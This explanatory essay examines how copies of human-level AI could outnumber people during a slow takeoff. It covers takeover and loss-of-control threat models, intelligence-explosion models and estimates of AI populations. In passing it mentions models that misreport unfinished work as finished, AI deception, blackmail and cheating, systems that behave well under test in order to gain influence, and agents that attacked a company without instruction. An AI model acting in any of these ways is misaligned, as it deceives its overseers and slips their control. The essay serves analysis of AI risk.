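# Many human-level AIs under slow takeoff: how they could outnumber people and what that means for alignment

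## The argument that human-level AI could outnumber people

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly any task a skilled person could do remotely on a computer. Some researchers argue that people could lose control of the world to such AI even if it never became much smarter than they are, because computers can run copies of it in numbers no human workforce could match. This argument does not require superintelligence, the better-known worry, which Nick Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The argument also fits a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years to go from human-level to far more capable, after weaker systems have already had large, visible effects on the economy.

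### Models, copies and alignment

The leading AI systems of the 2020s come from deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The program is a network of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The trained model is the long list of these numbers. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

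Copying the result takes no such effort. Suppose that a company has spent three months training a model on 100,000 chips, and that the model can do the work of a competent office professional. The calculation done in those three months is called training compute, and the company only has to do it once. To put the model to work, the company loads the weights onto its chips and feeds in some text. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is about 1,000 tokens. Each token requires a little more calculation, called inference compute, so the total grows with the amount of work.

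An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own task and working memory. If each chip can run ten instances (an illustrative figure), the 100,000 chips that trained the model can run a million. One instance might draft a lease while another looks for a fault in a hospital's booking software and a third answers letters to a tax office. An instance is called an agent if it works through many steps and uses software tools, for example to edit files or send messages. The instances don't interact unless somebody connects them, and the company can stop any of them without affecting the rest. A firm that wanted a million human lawyers would need a million people who had each spent about twenty years growing up and going to school.

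Whether this workforce is welcome depends on its alignment, meaning whether the AI has the aims and conduct that its developers and users intend. Developers work on alignment mostly in the later stages of training, when they reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they dislike. They reward the output, but the model may have produced it for reasons that nobody intended. For example, if the company's testers gave high marks to reports of finished work, the model might learn to report work as finished when it was not. One manager could deal with a human employee who did this, but every instance of the AI runs on the same weights, so the tendency can turn up in the lease, the booking software and the tax letters on the same day. This is a correlated failure, in which many instances fail in the same way because they share a cause. If the company finds the fault and knows how to cure it,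 it can retrain the model once and replace every copy, which an employer of a million people could not do.

### The premises

The argument that a population of such AIs could end with people losing control has five premises:

1. AI reaches about human level and stays near it long enough to matter.
2. Running a copy is cheap compared with training the model, so copies are many.
3. The number of AIs, or of the human workers whose output they match, grows past the number of people.
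4. Many of the AIs share alignment faults, and nobody corrects these faults in time.
5. The AIs act together, or their separate actions add up, so that people lose control.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems collectively do.

The argument requires AI to stay near human level for a while. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within days, nobody would have time to build up a population of human-level AIs, and the older argument about superintelligence would apply instead. Doubting that a human-level period will last is therefore no reason to feel safer.

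Cheap copies and a growing AI population depend on hardware, money and engineering, so people can at least try to estimate them. On their own, they establish little about loss of control. A billion AIs that did what their users wanted and stopped when asked would cause great upheaval, but some people would still be in charge of them. The danger comes from uncorrected alignment faults, where the evidence is also hardest to interpret. These faults could lead to loss of control in two ways. AIs might coordinate a revolt against people, or each might pursue a slightly wrong target in its ordinary work until nobody can change direction. An objection that rules out a revolt, such as evidence that AIs from rival companies would not cooperate, does not rule out the second, more gradual route.

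### How the argument developed

The idea that minds on computers would multiply predates current AI systems. In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994) assumed that designing AI from scratch might prove too hard, and asked what would happen if engineers instead learned to model a particular human brain and run it as software, which he called an upload. A copy of an upload could start work immediately, without a childhood or training. Hanson therefore expected that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build the hardware and someone could pay for it, with severe effects on wages.

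Bostrom extended the point to artificial minds of every kind, saying that another copy of a finished mind costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. He did not develop the idea much. He thought that efficiency might favour using all the computing power for a single super-intellect, and that the step from human level to superintelligence might take days, which would leave little time for a human-level population to grow. Numbers matter more in Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), where rapid, exact copying compresses centuries of human population growth into a fraction of one lifetime. They were concerned with ethics, particularly what people would owe to digital minds that vastly outnumbered them.

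Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff, in which developers would build cruder versions of powerful AI first, and these would already have transformed the world by the time the powerful kind arrived. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how people could still lose control. AI systems spread through companies, police forces and governments. Many pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported crime, and these drift away from what people wanted. Some systems may also acquire a tendency to expand their own influence, which training would have trouble removing because behaving well under test is a good way to gain influence. Christiano feared that society would eventually reach a point where it could not recover from what he called a "correlated automation failure". He expected faster progress to make this worse, but wrote that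 he was scared "even if we have several years". In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other workforce to fall back on, and the AIs could prevent them from undoing the change.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument from numbers in full in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Earlier treatments, especially Bostrom's, had attributed an AI victory to abilities that no person has, such as breaking into computers across the world or inventing weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky sets superintelligence aside and assumes that AIs can do roughly what people can. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

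The essay begins with a single AI system that can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, and Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for a year. Some copies could do paid work and use the proceeds to buy or rent hardware for more copies. Others could research how to use hardware more efficiently, so that the same hardware could run more of them. The population could grow to billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act here only through the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about them should worry about a similar number of AIs.

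Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves why they would do so to later essays. He argues that AIs could be copied in large numbers and that a united population of them would win, but in this essay he gives no grounds for expecting them to be misaligned or united. He does think the capacity alone shifts the burden of proof, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried", and people about to build one should have to explain why it would be safe. That is a fair reason to investigate the danger, though it doesn't establish how likely the danger is. The comparison with another planet also leaves out an advantage that people have over AIs. The inhabitants of another planet would have their own territory, whereas AIs run on machines that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky discusses this difficulty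 in an appendix.

One reason to argue from numbers is that many sceptics doubt that extra intelligence gives much power in an unpredictable world, and this argument does not require them to change their minds. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky maintains that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggests that 99% of the thoughts on Earth could one day occur inside AIs, and regrets that people worried about AI had talked so much about superintelligence and so little about numbers. However, a human-level AI is only about as powerful as one capable person. Unlike the case for a lone superintelligence, which would need no allies, this argument therefore depends on how many AIs there are and whether their efforts combine.

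Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar scenario in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a hopeful essay about what AI might do for health, poverty and peace. The "powerful AI" in the essay can use a computer in every way that a person working virtually can, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The instances can work on separate tasks or work together as human colleagues would. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He takes the same step as Karnofsky from one trained model to millions of workers, but Amodei's AIs are already somewhat above human level, since each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

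In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel. It repeats the definition and treats such AI as a national security problem. Amodei imagines advising a head of state after 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027. The adviser would want to know whether this new country was hostile, because Amodei thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore grants roughly what Karnofsky set out to show, then takes up the question Karnofsky had postponed. He rejects the view that AI cannot turn dangerous unprompted, citing deception, blackmail and cheating that researchers have already seen in AI systems. He also rejects the view that training inevitably produces a drive for power. In his account, models take on a mixture of humanlike characters from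 the text they learn from, and do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, as he reminded listeners in 2023, so both versions of the argument come from people close to one company.

In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work in large teams. At the start of the year people still had to design the teams. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* (2026) describes how hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor built a working web browser, with visible glitches, in nearly a week. Cursor had first tried agents of equal rank, but twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. The project worked once some agents planned and others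 carried out the plans. Agents now organise much of this themselves, as One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) reports. OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to work towards shared goals, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026). In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after dividing themselves into teams without being told to. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. People disagree about how much adding more agents will help. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues from the experiments so far that extra agents mainly add speed, and that how much they help solve harder problems often shrinks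 very quickly.

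## Human-level ability, slow takeoff and how long a human-level period could last

### Human-level ability and uneven skills

The argument from numbers uses a demanding definition of human-level AI. The AI must be able to do roughly every remote job, so a single weakness that matters in many jobs disqualifies it. Another definition averages over skills, so brilliance at mathematics can make up for poor graphic design. The choice of definition wouldn't matter for an AI that was middling at everything, but current AI's abilities are very uneven.

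In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic soon used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in the newsletter *AI #196*. In the same month the research group Epoch AI published the results of testing six models on ordinary work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

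An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. An employer can't do much with a chart that is only partly right, because if the data are correct but the axes are wrong, somebody has to notice and redraw it.

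Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, make models look closer to human workers than this. Hong and colleagues explain that test designers often choose tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks also required the models to gather background information and use tools, as its staff do. Naam reaches a similar view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. In both companies, AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest.

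This is partly because a program can check a proof in Lean, so a model can practise on a vast number of problems without a human marker, whereas nobody has an automatic check for whether a research plan is sensible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, rejects the idea of "human-level" AI. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts that weak AIs will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

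An average would hide this mixture, and it would depend on how much weight each skill was given. The remote-worker definition is more useful for judging whether people could lose control, because AIs that fail at some necessary tasks still need people to do them. But AI will meet that definition only when its weakest office skills reach human level, and by then its best skills will be far above anyone's. A population of AIs that had only just qualified would therefore be more powerful than the same number of people. It might also not stay at human level for long, since AI is especially strong at programming and mathematics, which AI research uses heavily.

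### What makes a takeoff slow

Takeoff is the transition from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), proposed that takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The full wording, which AI Impacts quotes, adds that an eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year one.

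Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest global growth in history. In Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms.

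In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, instead measured takeoff by what AI can do. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measure has an advantage when the worry is loss of control. A company that used its best AIs mainly for its own research might add little to world output while the danger grew, so Christiano's test would miss the danger.

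Both measures describe the speed of takeoff in calendar time. People often confuse speed with whether AI's abilities improve smoothly or in jumps, and with whether one project leads or many do. Christiano's essay itself ties all three together by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, widely distributed acceleration.

The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy was too small to notice, and then take over most of the economy soon afterwards. A comment under the post illustrates this with a simple model, which assumes that AI can replace people at any task, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output reaches 100. If AI output grows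 tenfold every year, that doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5.

| Growth of AI output | Total output four years before the first one-year doubling | Total output when that doubling begins | Total output one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 101 | 200 | 400 |
| Tenfold a year | 100 | 112.5 | 225 |

With threefold growth, total output almost doubles in the four years beforehand, and ordinary growth in human output would carry it past double, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow by Christiano's test. With tenfold growth, total output rises by only an eighth in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows by the same factor every year and never jumps. Conversely, a sudden discovery might produce a human-level AI so expensive to run that it took ten years to change the economy.

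Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes how a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after a fairly small improvement in predicting text. Nobody knew in advance that this would happen at that point.

Several companies were close to the lead in AI in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, a little behind the joint leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI. That could change if one company began to improve its AI much faster than the rest. There could be a large AI population whether or not that happens, because a single company could run millions of copies.

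### What could hold AI near human level

The argument's first premise is that AI stays near human level long enough to matter. At least five things could keep it there: a technical plateau, a government pause, a collapse in chip supply, restraint by AI companies, or very long training times.

Progress would plateau if current methods stopped working, or if the last few human abilities proved much harder to reproduce than the rest. One method can stall while another keeps improving models. OpenAI's base models improved little at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The finished models still became much more capable, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares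 OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3, which predicts text about equally well but has a capability score of 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. For AI to stay at one level for years, both kinds of progress would have to stop without anyone finding a third.

Governments are more likely to pause AI development at around human level than before it, because politicians who ignored weaker systems would find it harder to ignore one that could do their own staff's jobs. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could cause chip supply to collapse. That would limit the number of AIs as well as their abilities, because developers would have to rely on the hardware they already owned.

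Companies might also agree to wait. Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures and says that the industry must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in a limit based on how well models predict text. Lorica picks out two of them: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. So far these are only proposals. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's stock market listing document states that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier does not describe its own plans for developing and releasing models.

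Long training times would add less to the length of a human-level period. Leading models have typically taken around 100 days to train, and although future runs may take longer, a company can train one model while the previous one is in use. Training would therefore add some months for each generation of models. A human-level period of many years would need a real plateau in AI progress, a war or a political decision.

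MIRI argues that without such a decision AI would not stay near human level for long. After people automated a computational task, computers generally went on to do it far better than any person. AI programs for the board game Go took about a year to progress from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, started with no knowledge of Go and far surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It also says that developers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

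Go is a favourable example for MIRI, because the rules settle who has won and a program can play against itself as often as its developers like. Theorem-proving is similar, and AI's progress there has been much as MIRI would expect. Office work has no such rules for judging success, and in Epoch's trial the same models still fell short of an ordinary employee. The hardware argument is harder to answer. Even an AI that exactly matched a skilled person's judgement would read and write many times faster, so it would be human-level only in a limited sense. None of this shows how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it, which depends largely on how much AIs can speed up AI research.

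### How AI researchers could speed up AI research

Suppose a company's AIs can do all the work of its human researchers. They find better algorithms for training and running models. These let the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the larger team finds further improvements. If each round comes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs doing AI research drive accelerating AI progress. Forethought, a research organisation Davidson now writes for, studies a version it calls a software-only intelligence explosion, in which the improvement comes from better algorithms rather than more chips.

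A growing team does not guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the first doubling in algorithm quality takes 12 months, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. After the first doubling the company has twice as many AI researchers, so the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. The third takes less than 7 months and the fourth about 5. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much work as the one before, the second would take 15 months and the third nearly 19, so progress would slow. The dividing line is a factor of two, where the amount of work grows exactly as fast as the team.

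A standard growth model puts this more generally. Let Q be the quality of the algorithms, R the research effort and g the growth rate of Q. Then

g = k × Rᵐ ÷ Qⁿ

where k is a constant, m measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort, and n measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to Q, so g is proportional to Qᵐ⁻ⁿ. Progress accelerates if m is larger than n. The past offers a way to check. If Q has grown faster than the effort that went into improving it, m is probably larger than n. This is the conventional condition for an intelligence explosion, as Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

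One objection is that research needs chips as well as researchers. An AI researcher usually has to test ideas by training models. If the number of AI researchers doubles while the number of chips stays the same, each has half as many chips for experiments. Better algorithms partly make up for this by reducing the computation needed to train a test model of a given ability. But some ideas substantially improve only very large models, so small experiments can fail to show their value.

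Such ideas also make the historical check less reliable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Over a period when training runs grew that much, the technique would look like a fourfold improvement in algorithms, although much of the gain depended on extra chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not expect gains like that to continue. Davidson concedes that this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much.

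Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, raises a different problem. Standard models assume that a big enough team could make technology advance at any speed. In Trammell's example, a robot factory keeps adding engineers, but no number of them could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process. AI research has similar delays. Many steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and researchers have to combine their results and avoid duplicating one another's work.

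Trammell therefore adds a limit to the model. At any time there is a maximum amount of research effort that people or AIs can usefully divide up, and effort beyond that is wasted. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. What happens after AIs take over the research then depends on how quickly the limit rises:

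- If it rises at least as fast as the research effort, it never gets in the way, and the conventional condition decides whether there is an explosion.
- If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster than before but does not keep accelerating.

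An explosion therefore needs more than the conventional condition. Neither model predicts one if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on the limit, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion. AIs may be easier to coordinate than people, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and share results immediately. But AIs also tend to think alike, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

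### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested whether AI agents could improve a training method that people had already refined heavily. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six models the record from March and a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two made training 1% and 1.5% faster. METR's uncertain estimate is that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. These models are now a generation old, and METR did not test many agents working on the problem together, an experiment Trammell suggests running with NanoGPT.

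METR later reached a very different conclusion after its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with the company's data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports their finding that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it covers only abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence for the 80% from the public version, so outsiders can't check the two findings that matter most here.

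The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a late addition to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. If the cause was the same, Anthropic caught up by making the same one-time improvement in training, and its AI researchers deserve less of the credit. The timing fits this explanation, but METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked.

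OpenAI's log-perplexity figures allow a separate check. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each token of unseen text, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing, on average, among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76, at which OpenAI's major mathematical results began, corresponds to 2.1. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

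Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months at the new pace, compared with around three years at the old one. A human-level period could be much shorter at the new pace, so it matters what caused the change.

OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. Such a burst would end. Mowshowitz also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this. The figures show that progress can speed up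 sharply even before AIs do most of the research, but given these possible explanations, they do not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

### If the period lasts months

On this evidence, AI seems likely to stay at human level for a few months to a few years, unless people or events keep it there longer. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has reliably measured how far research can be divided up.

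If the human-level period lasted only months, there could still be millions of human-level AIs from the start, because the chips that trained the model could run them. But the AIs would have no time to expand in the way Karnofsky imagined, by earning money and paying for more hardware, because factories and power stations take years to build. There would also be little time for a gradual loss of control, since companies, police forces and governments would not hand over most of their work in half a year.

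The most important AIs would then be the ones doing research inside the AI companies. They would be designing their successors, and if they shared an alignment fault, people would have only months to find it. The successors would soon be far more capable than people, and the danger would then be the one Bostrom described.

The premises of the argument from numbers are also in tension, because a large AI population is itself a reason to expect a short human-level period. A company with a million spare AI workers could put them to work on AI research. The premises are most compatible if research is hard to divide and ordinary work is easy to divide, which is plausible. A million AIs could each handle a different lease, but if they were all looking for the same research improvement, they would mostly repeat one another's work. A government could also bring about a long period with a large population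 by banning the training of more capable models while letting companies run unlimited copies of existing ones.

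## How to count a population of AIs

Published estimates of how many AIs a stock of chips could run go from about 100,000 to 3 trillion. Nearly all of them come from one division:

population = compute available for running AIs ÷ compute needed to run one AI

Much of the spread in estimates comes from people defining "available" and "one AI" differently. The rest comes from differences in hardware and uncertainty about how much compute a human-level AI would need.

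### The two halves of the formula

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A model does roughly two of these per token for every weight it uses. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, and an instance that writes 10 tokens a second needs 2 trillion FLOP per second. Chips that deliver 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second could run a million such instances. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. Only these weights, called active parameters, count toward the FLOP per token, so such models need less compute than their full size suggests.

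The available compute depends on whose chips one counts. Many estimates use the chips that trained the model, since its developer had access to those. But the developer probably has other chips, and will want to keep some for training the next model. If the weights leaked onto the internet, anyone with suitable hardware could run copies, and the available compute would be closer to that of all the AI chips in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

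Chips also calculate much more slowly in practice than their rated maximum. Before a chip can calculate the next token, it has to fetch the weights and the instance's working memory from its memory chips. If fetching takes longer than calculating, the calculating circuits sit idle. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve only 5–30% of their theoretical maximum. Some forecasters therefore use memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, instead of FLOP. The choice affects their estimates because the two grow at different rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the chips' calculating capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

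### What counts as one AI

The most obvious unit to count is the instance, but instances are not fully separate. A group of chips usually loads the weights once and runs many instances together, adding one token to each at every step. The operator can fit in more instances by running each one more slowly, so their number can rise sharply in an afternoon without any new chips.

Sessions also differ in how much they do. A chatbot waiting for its next question uses almost no compute. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) excludes such tools and counts only "digital employees" that think and act on their own for 40 hours a week, like a full-time worker.

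Counting tasks would avoid the problem of idle sessions, but tasks vary in size. Suppose a law firm asks an agent to check a 200-page contract. The agent starts 20 more agents, gives each ten pages and combines what they find. That is one task done by 21 instances, which together might replace a day of one lawyer's work.

For comparisons with people, the most useful unit is the digital worker, which is the amount of AI activity that matches one human worker's output on tasks the AI can do. The sum is then:

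digital workers = tokens produced in a day ÷ tokens needed to do one person's daily work

Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens a second. The table shows how many instances it could run, and how many people working at their desks they would match, under different assumptions about speed and the number of tokens an AI needs for a task that takes a person an hour.

| Speed of each instance | Tokens per one-hour task | Instances | Time an instance takes | Human workers matched |
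|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens a second | 100,000 | 50,000 | 83 minutes | 36,000 |
| 100 tokens a second | 100,000 | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 36,000 |
| 100 tokens a second | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 3,600 |

Changing the speed changes the number of instances fivefold but doesn't affect the output, which changes tenfold with the tokens per task. An AI that never stops also works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, 168 a week instead of about 40, so the 36,000 workers in the first two rows would equal about 150,000 full-time employees.

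Speed and numbers are only partly interchangeable. Ten slow instances can answer ten telephones at once, which one fast instance cannot, but the fast one will finish a long proof sooner because each step depends on the one before. Fast instances also tend to cost more per token, since the chips can serve fewer sessions at a time.

A headcount can therefore mislead if it leaves out how fast each AI thinks. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, includes a *Compute Forecast* in which the leading company runs about a million copies of its best AI on 6% of its compute. That is fewer copies than in the other estimates, but each thinks 50 times as fast as a person, so by thinking speed they match 50 million people. If they work around the clock, they match over 200 million full-time employees. Similarly, the "millions" of fast instances in Amodei's "country of geniuses" are equivalent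 to between ten million and several hundred million people, before adjusting for their longer hours or greater ability.

Someone who wants to know whether people still do most of the world's thinking should look at output. Someone who has to monitor the AIs will care more about the number of instances, because each one takes its own actions. For correlated failures, the relevant count may be the number of different models, which could be one.

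### Estimates from training compute

Davidson's 2023 estimate for GPT-4 uses the simplest form of the formula. He assumed that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and lasted 115 days, or about 10 million seconds, so the chips must have delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token of training text. A rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling says that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens of text per weight. A model with N weights then takes

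6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies a model with 500 billion parameters, which takes 10¹² FLOP to produce each token. The training chips could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that one worker produces 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, so the chips could run 300,000 workers.

The calculation assumes that chips do as much useful work when they run a model as when they train it, which is optimistic. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token and running takes 2, so the compute used to train a model can produce three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. Under Davidson's assumptions, GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, and its training chips could produce 30 trillion in another 115 days. The number of weights cancels out, so the population depends on the number of training tokens, the length of training and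 how fast a worker produces tokens.

Davidson expected later models to have larger populations, even though each copy would need more compute to run, because training compute would grow faster than the compute needed per copy. If GPT-5 had ten times as many weights as GPT-4 and were trained on ten times as much text, it would take 100 times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. The training chips could then run 3 million copies of GPT-5, and another step of the same size would give 30 million copies of GPT-6.

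OpenAI did not build GPT-5 that way. Epoch AI estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson inferred for GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already assumed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that better algorithms would keep the cost of running the best models roughly flat, noting that GPT-4 by then cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He estimated that the first AI able to do everything a person can would amount to perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

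A different approach ignores existing models and supposes that a human-level AI would need as much calculation as a human brain. Nobody knows how much that is, but 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is a common guess. The choice between these approaches makes a great difference. Take an imaginary training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a hundred times GPT-4's, that lasts 100 days. Its chips deliver about 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and could run the following numbers of AIs at 10 tokens a second:

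| Assumption about running cost | FLOP per second for one AI | AIs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI needs as much calculation as a brain | 10¹⁵ | 460,000 |
| The model grows with training compute, as under Chinchilla scaling | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 million |
| Each token costs the same as Davidson's GPT-4 | 10¹³ | 46 million |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the results differ by a factor of 100. This disagreement is about the technology, and it will be settled only when somebody builds a human-level AI and measures how much hardware it needs to run.

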